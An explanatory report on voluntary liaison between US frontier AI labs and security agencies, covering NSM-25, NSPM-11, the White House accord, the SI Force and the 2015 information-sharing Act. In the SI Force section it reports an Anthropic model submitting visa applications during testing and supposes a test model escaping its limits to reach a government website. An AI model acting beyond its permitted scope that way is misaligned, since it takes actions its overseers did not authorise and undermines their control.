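# Voluntary liaison and counterintelligence partnerships between frontier AI labs and security agencies

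## What passes between AI labs and security agencies

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several maintain a liaison with government security agencies, meaning a standing exchange of information that no law requires of either side. An agency may warn a lab that a foreign intelligence service is targeting its models. A lab may tell an agency that state hackers have been using its product, let officials test a model before release, or privately brief the White House on what it expects to build next.

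Most of this is recent in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) announced an AI Security Center in 2023, and Breaking Defense reported that the agency's director, General Paul Nakasone, wanted the center to help industry understand threats to its intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI made research and testing agreements with a Commerce Department body in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to models. He also signed a national security memorandum that month, NSPM-11, replacing a 2024 directive, NSM-25, and instructing agencies to partner with AI companies.

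### What a lab has that a foreign state would want

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, a US policy research organization, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organization's work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model whose weights stay private costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. Thefts may still have occurred, since a lab would have good reasons to keep quiet about one and might not know it had happened.

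Spies would probably most want the weights of models that have not yet been released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a state would need to steal internal models before their release to reach the frontier rather than follow some months behind. Outsiders cannot tell exactly how well each lab guards these models. RAND's 2024 scale has five security levels, the lowest of which stops amateur hackers and the highest of which withstands the world's best attackers. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level two.

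*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of training methods, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, whereas a thief who takes a training method must still supply the chips, data and engineers but can use the method on every later model. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have used it to improve each model it went on to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

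Methods are also harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep weights on a few secured servers, but know-how spreads through code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, and experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that one could leak in an overheard phone call or at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes an adversary could use to get such knowledge. The 20 experts they consulted rated the human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. Staff are therefore targets even if they have no access to the weights. For similar reasons, a rival state would be interested in a lab's plans, such as when the next training run starts or which line of research the lab has quietly dropped.

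### What a government wants to know about the lab

Officials, for their part, want to know what the lab's best models can do, including unreleased ones, and how American models compare with foreign ones. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives both as aims of the testing agreements it announced in May 2026. The June executive order also directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

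Security agencies also want to use the models, which is different from wanting information about them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model for security testing. An analyst who uses a commercial product learns roughly what any other customer learns. Kosiba did not disclose whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased system, so his remark is weak evidence that the agency can see models before they reach the market.

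The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. Its public text contains no similar directive about American labs, though the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. What officials know about an American lab's unreleased work therefore depends heavily on what the lab chooses to show them.

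### The agencies

The NSA is the main US agency for signals intelligence (intercepting communications) and has a large role in cyber defense. Its AI Security Center now appears on its site as the Super Intelligence Security Center, using the administration's name for AI. The center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA works with industry. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, the center's mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among companies that supply the military. A lab with mostly civilian customers fits that description poorly. NSPM-11 partly addresses this by directing the NSA to work through the center with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI.

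The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and leads counterintelligence inside the United States, so a lab would normally report a suspected spy on its staff to the FBI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps critical infrastructure operators defend theirs.

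Jay Clayton, the current Director of National Intelligence, oversees the intelligence agencies. In October 2026 President Trump gave him a second job that bears directly on the labs, leading the "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force. This task force coordinates federal work on AI and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

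Unlike the security agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is a technical body that tests models and has no intelligence-gathering role or police powers. It sits within NIST, at the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary has made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. But the June order has the NSA's director decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models", so a lab with a new model has at least two agencies to approach. Ropes & Gray's legal note *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the order's choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

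### Four kinds of exchange

Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying, theft or sabotage by foreign states. An FBI agent who tells a lab that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers is doing counterintelligence, and so is the lab when it investigates. Threat intelligence is information about who attackers are, what they target, and what technical traces they leave. It often supports counterintelligence, but labs and agencies can also share it without a particular suspect or victim in mind, for example as a list of suspicious internet addresses.

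In model testing, officials or evaluators working with them try out a model themselves. In a capability briefing, a lab privately tells officials or legislators what its models can do or soon will. Both can cover the same capabilities, but testers can find things that the lab missed or left out. People at a briefing hear what the lab has decided to tell them, and they must largely take its word unless they have test results.

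Few of these channels run to a published timetable. Usually some event sets them off: a warning, an incident, a model nearing release.

| Who tells whom | What is told | How often | Foreign attackers or the lab's own progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, FBI or another agency to a lab | Warnings of spying or theft; attackers' targets and methods | When an agency has something and decides to share it | Foreign attackers |
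| Agencies to all labs and the public | Joint advisories on a threat, with suggested defenses | Occasionally | Foreign attackers |
| Lab to the FBI | A suspected insider or break-in | When the lab suspects one and chooses to report it | Foreign attackers, though the evidence may expose what the lab holds |
| Lab to agencies | State hackers' misuse of its models: accounts, targets, traces | Case by case | Foreign attackers, with some light on what the model can do |
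| Labs and infrastructure operators with the Treasury, NSA and CISA | Software flaws, and the order in which to fix them | Continuing, through a clearinghouse that the June 2026 order set in motion | Neither directly; the finds hint at a model's skill |
| Lab to CAISI | Access to models before and after release | Model by model; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | The lab's own progress |
| Lab to agencies under the June 2026 order | Access to models with strong hacking abilities | Per qualifying model, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it | The lab's own progress |
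| Government testers to the lab | Findings about its model | After testing, as the agencies see fit | The lab's own progress |
| Lab to the White House or Congress | Capability briefings | By invitation or at the lab's request | The lab's own progress |

The last column matters most for judging a partnership, because a channel can carry a lot of information about attackers and almost none about the lab. One example is the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from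 American models since at least late 2024. They list the models that several of these companies drew on, describe the middlemen who disguised the traffic, and urge American labs to watch for odd patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they see. Labs can act on this information, and some of it may well have come from their own usage records. But the advisory does not reveal what any American lab plans to release next.

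Labs have reason to want more of this kind of help, because a private company facing a foreign intelligence service cannot see most of what its own government sees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field most needs. The leaders ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. That ranking fits the labs' lack of access, though it reflects a small group's judgment, and several of the researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing to labs and governments.

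Information about attackers sometimes reveals something about the lab too. A lab that reports how a hacker used its model to break into a network also reveals that the model is good enough to help. A lab that calls in the FBI after a break-in may have to explain what was on the server. Officials who collect enough of these details could learn something about the lab's progress, but only about the models that somebody attacked or misused.

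For testing, developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. According to NIST, the models CAISI has tested include state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased.

### What "voluntary" means

No law penalizes a lab for staying silent in these channels, though separate laws compel some disclosures. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, expressly rules out using its early-access scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Labs' own promises are also loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, quotes Elon Musk's xAI as saying it "may" give agencies unredacted versions of its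 safety publications and "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent and seriously harmful event if it decides this is warranted. The reviewers gave xAI 25% for information sharing.

The government is also free to withhold information from labs. Under NSPM-11, partnerships with willing companies "may include" threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and joint red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The memorandum creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a lab could not use it to force the FBI to disclose that one of its employees is a foreign agent.

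A lab that declines to share information can still put its government business at risk. Many labs sell to the government or would like to, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies mainly concern matters such as a supplier's power to switch off or alter a system that the military relies on, and they don't explicitly cover refusing to share information. The memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible ground for keeping a company on for up to a year, so an agency could continue exchanging warnings with a firm that the government was otherwise dropping.

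The prospect of favor is a less visible incentive. Labs that join the early-access scheme help choose which outside partners receive a powerful model first, and any company that expects new rules benefits from goodwill in Washington. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the headline terms of the White House accord six AI firms signed in September 2026 were internal controls, audits and board oversight. These terms concern how a firm governs itself more than what it tells an agency, but a lab may still sign for the sake of the relationship.

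Fear is another reason a lab might cooperate. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on certain military uses of its models, and the dispute went to court. Defense One reported that the NSA nevertheless had exemptions that let it use Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, and that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to a later version during a separate dispute over export controls. Although the Pentagon's complaint was about military use rather than withheld information, executives at another lab would be naive to ignore the episode when an agency asks them for something the law does not require.

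The number of meetings, warnings or signed agreements is a poor measure of how well informed a government is. Officials who test a finished model learn what it can do, but they usually learn much less about how the lab made it and nothing certain about the model now in training. Assessing each channel requires asking what the government learns through it and what the lab can withhold.

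## The presidential directives behind the partnerships, 2024 to 2026

Much of what US agencies now offer AI labs goes back to two presidential memoranda. President Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, and President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. These memoranda direct the president's own officials and can't compel private companies, so the relevant terms for a lab seeking help are what each one requires agencies to do, and by when.

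A directive's wording affects how strongly it binds agencies. If the text names an agency, uses "shall" and sets a deadline, some official has an assignment that a superior can ask about. Declaring that something "is the policy of the United States Government" gives officials grounds to act but doesn't require any particular official to do so. "May include" leaves the choice to the agency.

### NSM-25 on foreign spying

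Section 3.2 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the public text of NSM-25, covers foreign intelligence threats. It lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage as techniques that rival states have used to gain access to American science, then assigns only a few tasks in response.

National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had 90 days to review the government's standing intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies identify foreign threats to the AI industry and related sectors such as chipmaking. ODNI also had 180 days to work with the Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them.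 The same agencies then had to keep working to reduce those risks.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, was also to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to model weights, proprietary training techniques or algorithmic improvements.

Agencies were to do all of this work among themselves. It would have affected a lab only indirectly, if analysts who were collecting more about foreign operations then had more to warn the lab about.

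### The promise of counterintelligence for developers

*Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a White House fact sheet released the day Biden signed the memorandum, says the memorandum made rivals' operations against the American AI sector a top-tier priority for intelligence collection. It says the memorandum also directed agencies to give AI developers the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" they needed to protect their inventions. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reported the same day that the memorandum contained both provisions.

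No numbered task in the public text matches either claim. On priorities, Biden ordered a review and recommendations but did not set a priority. On counterintelligence, section 3.2(a) makes it policy to protect AI intellectual property from foreign intelligence threats and, "as necessary", to give appropriate help to organizations outside government. That sentence names no agency, sets no deadline and doesn't mention warnings.

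The closest thing to an assignment is section 3.3(h)(ii), which directed the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA to publish, "where appropriate", unclassified guidance on known AI vulnerabilities and threats. Because attackers can read published guidance too, it can't include the warning a lab would most want, that a particular foreign service is trying to recruit a particular engineer.

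The fact sheet may still have been accurate, because NSM-25 had a classified annex that could have contained an instruction to pass warnings to companies. But a lab that had never seen the annex could not have quoted it. A security chief who asked the FBI for a briefing in 2025 could cite a statement of policy and a press document, but an agent who declined would not have violated any published instruction.

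### NSM-25 on testing

The memorandum gave much firmer instructions on testing. Section 3.3 made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary tests before and after a model's release. The Commerce Department was to lead unclassified testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems acting on their own. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks.

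Within 180 days, the institute was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation", so the labs could refuse. It had to share its findings with the national security adviser and the developer. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally be the one to tell the lab.

The NSA, through its AI Security Center, was directed to develop fast, systematic classified tests within 120 days to measure how much a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The Energy Department received a similar task for nuclear and radiological risks, including a first evaluation within 30 days of getting a model.

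Every agency that tested AI systems also had to share its results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. On paper, this would have given a civilian body most of what the government knew about frontier models.

The instruction most relevant to getting advance notice of what labs were building is in section 4.1, which covers hiring and buying. It directed the Defense Department and ODNI to keep in touch with AI companies, defense firms and investors to understand emerging capabilities. It set no deadline and required no written product, so officials could have met it by attending conferences.

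### What agencies carried out before June 2026

Both counterintelligence tasks were due after Biden left office, which made them less likely to be completed. The review of intelligence priorities was due on January 22, 2025, two days after he left, and the supply-chain list was due in April. His successor left NSM-25 formally in force for more than a year before rescinding it. Agencies normally classify work like this, so the lack of public information about either task is weak evidence that ODNI neglected it.

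Better evidence may exist inside the government. Section 6 required several agencies, including ODNI and the Defense and Commerce departments, to send the president a detailed report on their actions under each part of the memorandum. The first reports were due by late July 2025, with more due every year for at least five years. The NSA had to add its own report as an appendix. Section 6 did not require anyone to publish these reports.

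The public record on testing is clearer. Section 3.3 partly confirmed an existing arrangement, since the institute had signed agreements with two labs two months earlier. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the target of two pre-release tests looks modest, but that total doesn't show whether the institute met the target on time.

The NSA's progress is harder to judge. The classified hacking tests in Trump's June 2026 executive order sound a lot like the job Biden had given the NSA 20 months earlier. The NSA may never have finished that job. Or it may have had working tests, and the White House wanted something narrower, a formal threshold for deciding which models deserve extra scrutiny.

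### NSPM-11, section 4(c)

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says Trump scrapped NSM-25 because it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers, reasons that have little to do with spying. It describes the new security partnerships as something the new memorandum "offers" to willing companies, which is a fair description.

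Section 4(c) of the White House memorandum gave four officials 120 days to develop those partnerships: the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the energy secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who was to act through the AI Security Center. The aim was to help secure the country's most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* links that phrase to an April White House account of Chinese labs sending millions of queries to American models to copy their abilities.

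Developing the partnerships is mandatory, since the text uses "shall", but their contents are optional. They "may include" six kinds of help, so an agency that offered a lab only joint research would have complied.

Sharing threat intelligence is first on the list and most closely matches the promise in the 2024 fact sheet. The text doesn't specify who shares with whom, so it covers agencies telling labs about attackers as well as labs telling agencies. The word "counterintelligence" doesn't appear in NSPM-11's public text, so an agency could share plenty of technical data on attackers without ever warning a lab about a compromised employee.

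The next item, joint AI red-team exercises, does not specify the target. Officials and lab staff might attack the lab's network together, which would mostly show where its defenses are weak, or they might attack a model, which would show officials first-hand what it can do. A lab that agrees to an exercise without settling the target could end up giving officials a capability test when it expected a security check.

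For personnel vetting, the memorandum speaks of "assisting", so the company still decides whom to hire and trust. How much the help is worth depends on which records the agency can search and what it may tell an employer. The text covers neither. (A separate provision, for a reserve of outside experts, concerns people who would help the government.)

Joint security research must be work that the private sector cannot do alone. Defenses against the most capable state attackers are an obvious candidate. A lab that only wanted a subsidy for ordinary security engineering would struggle to qualify.

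The data-center item covers the physical and cyber security of "our Nation's data centers" in general. Labs often rent computing power from other companies, and in those cases the agency may need to deal mainly with those companies. The lab could benefit from the work without seeing much of it.

The last item is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", meaning companies that supply the military. This may be the most practical item for a lab with mostly civilian customers, because the memorandum lets the NSA treat such a lab much like a defense supplier without making it one. The memorandum doesn't specify which services are available or who pays for them.

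Section 4(c) of the memorandum, which was written to protect labs, oddly gives no role to the FBI, CISA or CAISI, three of the bodies a lab is most likely to deal with. The FBI is left out despite its lead on counterintelligence. The memorandum's addressees include the FBI's director and the secretary of homeland security, whose department contains CISA, but not the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. None of these agencies loses any power it already had, so an FBI agent can still warn a lab about a spy. The section's only remedy for confusion between agencies is a sentence asking them to coordinate their approaches to industry "when practicable".

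### What agencies had done by the October deadline

The 120 days ran out on October 3, 2026. No agency appears to have announced that the partnerships were in place. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't require anyone to report on them to the president or the public.

The best evidence of activity comes from August, when the NSA's Tim Kosiba said that "a lot of conversations" were happening with industry, especially frontier companies, according to Defense One. He named no companies and was talking mostly about the NSA getting and using models, so the conversations may not have involved helping labs protect their models.

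The September advisory on Chinese distillation, from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, addresses the threat named in section 4(c). It shows that agencies were working on the problem and were willing to name companies. But section 4(c) gives no role to two of the three agencies, and any lab could read the advisory without being a partner. The Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies are even weaker evidence of partnership, because they were announced in May 2026, before Trump signed the memorandum, and were for running the companies' AI on classified military networks.

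Partnerships could exist without any announcement. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex by early September, and a lab might not want its rivals or some of its staff to know it works with the NSA. So a lab that wants this help should ask the AI Security Center directly and cite section 4(c), rather than assume a program already exists.

### How much changed between the two memoranda

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials disagree about how much Trump changed Biden's policy. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a real shift, because Biden sent frontier-model testing through NIST, a civilian standards body, while Trump brought it inside the national security agencies and made it a term of their contracts. Nguyen counts threat intelligence among the inducements that a government unable to build the best models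 itself can offer the companies that do. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policies and worries more about whether anyone will trust this White House to carry them out.

Horowitz is more accurate about protecting labs from spies. The aim in 2026 is much the same as in 2024, and section 4(c) mainly turns a vague policy into an assignment for named officials. Nguyen is right that policy on testing changed, though less sharply than he suggests, since CAISI was still signing new agreements with labs as late as May 2026.

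When Trump rescinded NSM-25, CAISI lost its presidential designation as the labs' main contact, and its claim to that role now rests on a decision by the commerce secretary. The rescission also ended the rule that agencies share test results within 30 days, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent. A lab can therefore no longer assume that what it shows the NSA will reach CAISI, or the other way round.

### The accord and the SI Force

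The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026, sets voluntary rules for how labs should run their own affairs, which neither memorandum did. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

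Mascellino describes a two-page document with four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into outside systems. An internal team, and then an external auditor, should check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

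Reports under this scheme go to the company's own board. A government would have to ask the company for the auditor's findings, and the company could refuse. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

Trump announced the SI Force five days later, with Clayton in charge. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job includes outreach to AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others.

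An embarrassing incident at a lab prompted the force's first official action. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while being tested (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the force had formally adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

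This demand could give officials more information about labs' own work than anything in section 4(c). From a report that a test model escaped its limits and reached a government website, officials would learn something about what the model can do, possibly months before its release. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the body that asks for these reports. The demand is worded as an order, but the accord signed two weeks earlier was voluntary, and a lab would be right to ask what legal authority supports the request before deciding how much detail to give.

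In December the force and the six companies set dates for the accord's promises, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the five calls for a company to send an auditor's findings to an agency.

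The two memoranda put nearly all the work on agencies, whereas the accord and the SI Force put most of it on the companies.

| Directive | What it asks of agencies | What it asks of labs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, section 3.2 (October 2024, rescinded June 2026) | Review intelligence priorities; list weak points in the AI supply chain; consider AI know-how when reviewing foreign investments | Nothing | Review due January 2025, list due April 2025 |
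| NSM-25, section 3.3 (October 2024, rescinded June 2026) | Seek pre-release tests of at least two models; build classified cyber tests at the NSA; share results with the AI Safety Institute | Cooperation with testing, if willing | Cyber tests due February 2025, pre-release tests due April 2025 |
| NSPM-11, section 4(c) (June 2026) | Develop security partnerships, with six optional kinds of help | Nothing, unless a lab chooses to take part | Due October 3, 2026 |
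| White House Accord (September 2026) | No specific task | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor and board oversight | No dates in the original text |
| SI Force (October 2026 onward) | Coordinate federal work on AI | Report incidents; meet the dates agreed for the accord's promises | December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027, for the accord's promises |

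## Choosing an agency and agreeing terms

No US agency runs a single front desk for AI labs, so a lab that wants a liaison has to choose where to start. The main options are the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the FBI, and the industry collaborative at CISA. (Labs arrange model testing separately, under CAISI's own agreements.)

### The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

Through its intercepts, the NSA may learn of an attack before the lab does. A lab can get its help in two ways.

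One is a set of free services that the NSA offers to any company that has Defense Department contracts or access to the department's non-public information. The services include threat intelligence, a filter that stops staff computers from connecting to malicious domains, a check of the company's internet-facing systems, and automated test attacks on its internal network. Coalfire Federal's *Free CMMC Compliance Assistance* quotes the NSA's instructions for joining: the company emails the agency, the agency confirms that the company qualifies, and the company signs a simple form. Commercial providers do the installation, sometimes in under 30 minutes.

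In return, the NSA gets to analyze the domain lookups that pass through the filter to see how foreign states target defense companies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *NSA's Free Cybersecurity Services*. A lab's lookups could show which suppliers, cloud services and outside tools its staff use, though not how good its next model is. Eligibility depends on defense work, so a lab that falls out with the Pentagon could lose these services along with its contracts.

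The other option is a direct partnership with the NSA, which chooses its partners. Kristina Walter, then the center's chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that the center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies but wanted only a small number of "big frontier companies" in AI. The NSA would tell them what it knew about state hackers targeting or misusing AI. Walter wouldn't name the companies and said the choice depended on their impact on national security.

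Walter also insisted that the center's work with companies plays no role in American offensive hacking. Outsiders can't check that, so a lab that cares about it should ask for a written assurance. Another NSA official said the agency learned that hackers were targeting a partner company's product, bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine, and worked on the threat with four industry partners. If the product were an AI model, the NSA might well ask to examine it.

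### The FBI

A lab normally starts with its local FBI field office. Agents there can investigate, seek warrants and make arrests, which the NSA and CISA cannot do. The FBI also runs InfraGard, a membership program for people who work in critical infrastructure, and helps run the Domestic Security Alliance Council, which is for security chiefs at large companies. Both are useful for meeting agents before anything goes wrong, but not for sharing a lab's secrets, because many other companies take part.

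The FBI asks for little at first. Once it opens a case, agents may want logs, devices and interviews with staff, and the lab no longer controls the pace. Prosecutors may later have to disclose some of the material in court.

### CISA's industry collaborative

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative brings together federal agencies, companies and foreign partners. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how members can report attacks on AI systems. It imposes no requirements but urges members to share "early and often". According to ExecutiveGov, its checklist covers what happened, how the company detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. A lab should decide beforehand how precisely to describe an unreleased model if one is affected.

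A lab that reports to CISA may not get much back. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for sharing threat intelligence, said that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year and blamed cuts in staff and funding. CISA's advantage is that reports sent through its official channel get the strongest legal protection.

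### The 2015 Act

That protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often confusingly shortened to CISA 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", the technical facts needed to describe or identify a threat, and "defensive measures" against one. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, gives examples, such as a server log showing that an internet address has been probing for an unpatched flaw.

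The Act is in force in early December 2026 but will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it. Its original term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, with some gaps. The February 2026 renewal retroactively covered the earlier lapse (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The House's version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years. The Senate's version would not, and Senator Rand Paul is holding out for new limits on how officials deal with speech online (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Anything a lab shares before a lapse stays protected afterward, but a lab that shares during a lapse would have to rely on Congress to renew the Act retroactively again.

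While the Act is in force, a company that shares an indicator gets several protections:

- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can sue the company for sharing the indicator, but for reports to the government this holds only if the company follows the Act's reporting process. Workplace Privacy Report's *Federal Agencies Offer Guidance on Sharing Information About Cyber Threats* (2016) lists the qualifying routes as the Department of Homeland Security's automated feed, web form and email, plus industry sharing centers.
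- **Public records.** Agencies must withhold the indicator from anyone who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act.
- **Trade secrets.** Sharing doesn't waive trade-secret protection. Agencies must treat the indicator as the company's proprietary information if the company labels it that way.
- **Regulation.** Officials can't use the indicator to regulate the company's lawful activities, although it may inform rules on cybersecurity.
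- **Antitrust.** Companies can exchange indicators, and help each other deal with threats, without breaking antitrust law.

A company that emails an indicator directly to the NSA can keep the other protections but would probably lose its protection from lawsuits. Congress also barred the president from letting the NSA run a second official channel. But the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* extends the lawsuit protection to follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared. The safest order is therefore to file with CISA first and then discuss the report with the NSA or the FBI.

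The Act also makes it hard for a lab to tell only one agency, because its procedures require officials to pass indicators to seven bodies: the Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and Treasury departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Those include the parent departments of CAISI, the NSA and the FBI. Agencies can use what they receive to defend networks, respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecute crimes such as hacking, espionage and trade-secret theft.

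### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not cover information about a lab's own model capabilities as such. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2018) would not cover a benchmark score, a training plan or a release date. Some cases are borderline. A software flaw that a model discovers is an indicator, even though reporting it reveals something about the model's skill. A description of what a thief took, which could include model weights, is also an indicator.

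The 2015 Act also doesn't cover much of counterintelligence, because it defines a threat as involving an action on or through an information system. If a stranger offers an engineer money at a conference, the lab can tell the FBI, but the Act probably won't protect the report.

Distillation is harder to classify because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, which might describe some distillation through ordinary accounts. The case for coverage would be stronger if the distiller used stolen logins or tried to defeat a security control. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add distillation attacks to them.

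For information outside the Act, labs have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, known as Exemption 4. It can cover capability results if the lab actually keeps them private. A lab should label such material confidential and get the agency's written promise to keep it confidential. Exemption 4 only limits release to the public, though. It doesn't stop one agency from passing the material to another or give agencies a right to withhold it from Congress.

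The antitrust protection is also narrow. Labs can share attackers' addresses and methods, but the U.S. Code expressly gives no permission to exchange prices, customer lists or "future competitive planning". Labs on a joint call about an intrusion should therefore not discuss when they will release their next models.

### Terms to settle in advance

Each side should name a main contact and a deputy, with a phone number that someone answers at night. The lab should also decide who can approve a disclosure at night when its lawyers are unavailable.

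**Non-disclosure.** *National Secure Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2023), an NSA leaflet posted by Cyber Florida, says that non-disclosure agreements underpin all the partnerships it describes. The lab should check that its agreement protects the lab's information as well as the NSA's.

**Permitted uses.** The Act's limits apply only to indicators and defensive measures. For anything else it shares, the lab should ask for a written limit, such as a promise that the agency will use a description of a model's abilities only for security work and not in contract decisions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why a lab might want such a limit.

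**Onward sharing.** The agreement should say which agencies, contractors and foreign partners may see the material, and whether the lab will be told before it is shared. The Act leaves existing and future contracts with agencies intact, so a signed agreement probably limits sharing more firmly than a label on a document. Lawyers would still need to reconcile the agreement with the duty to pass indicators on.

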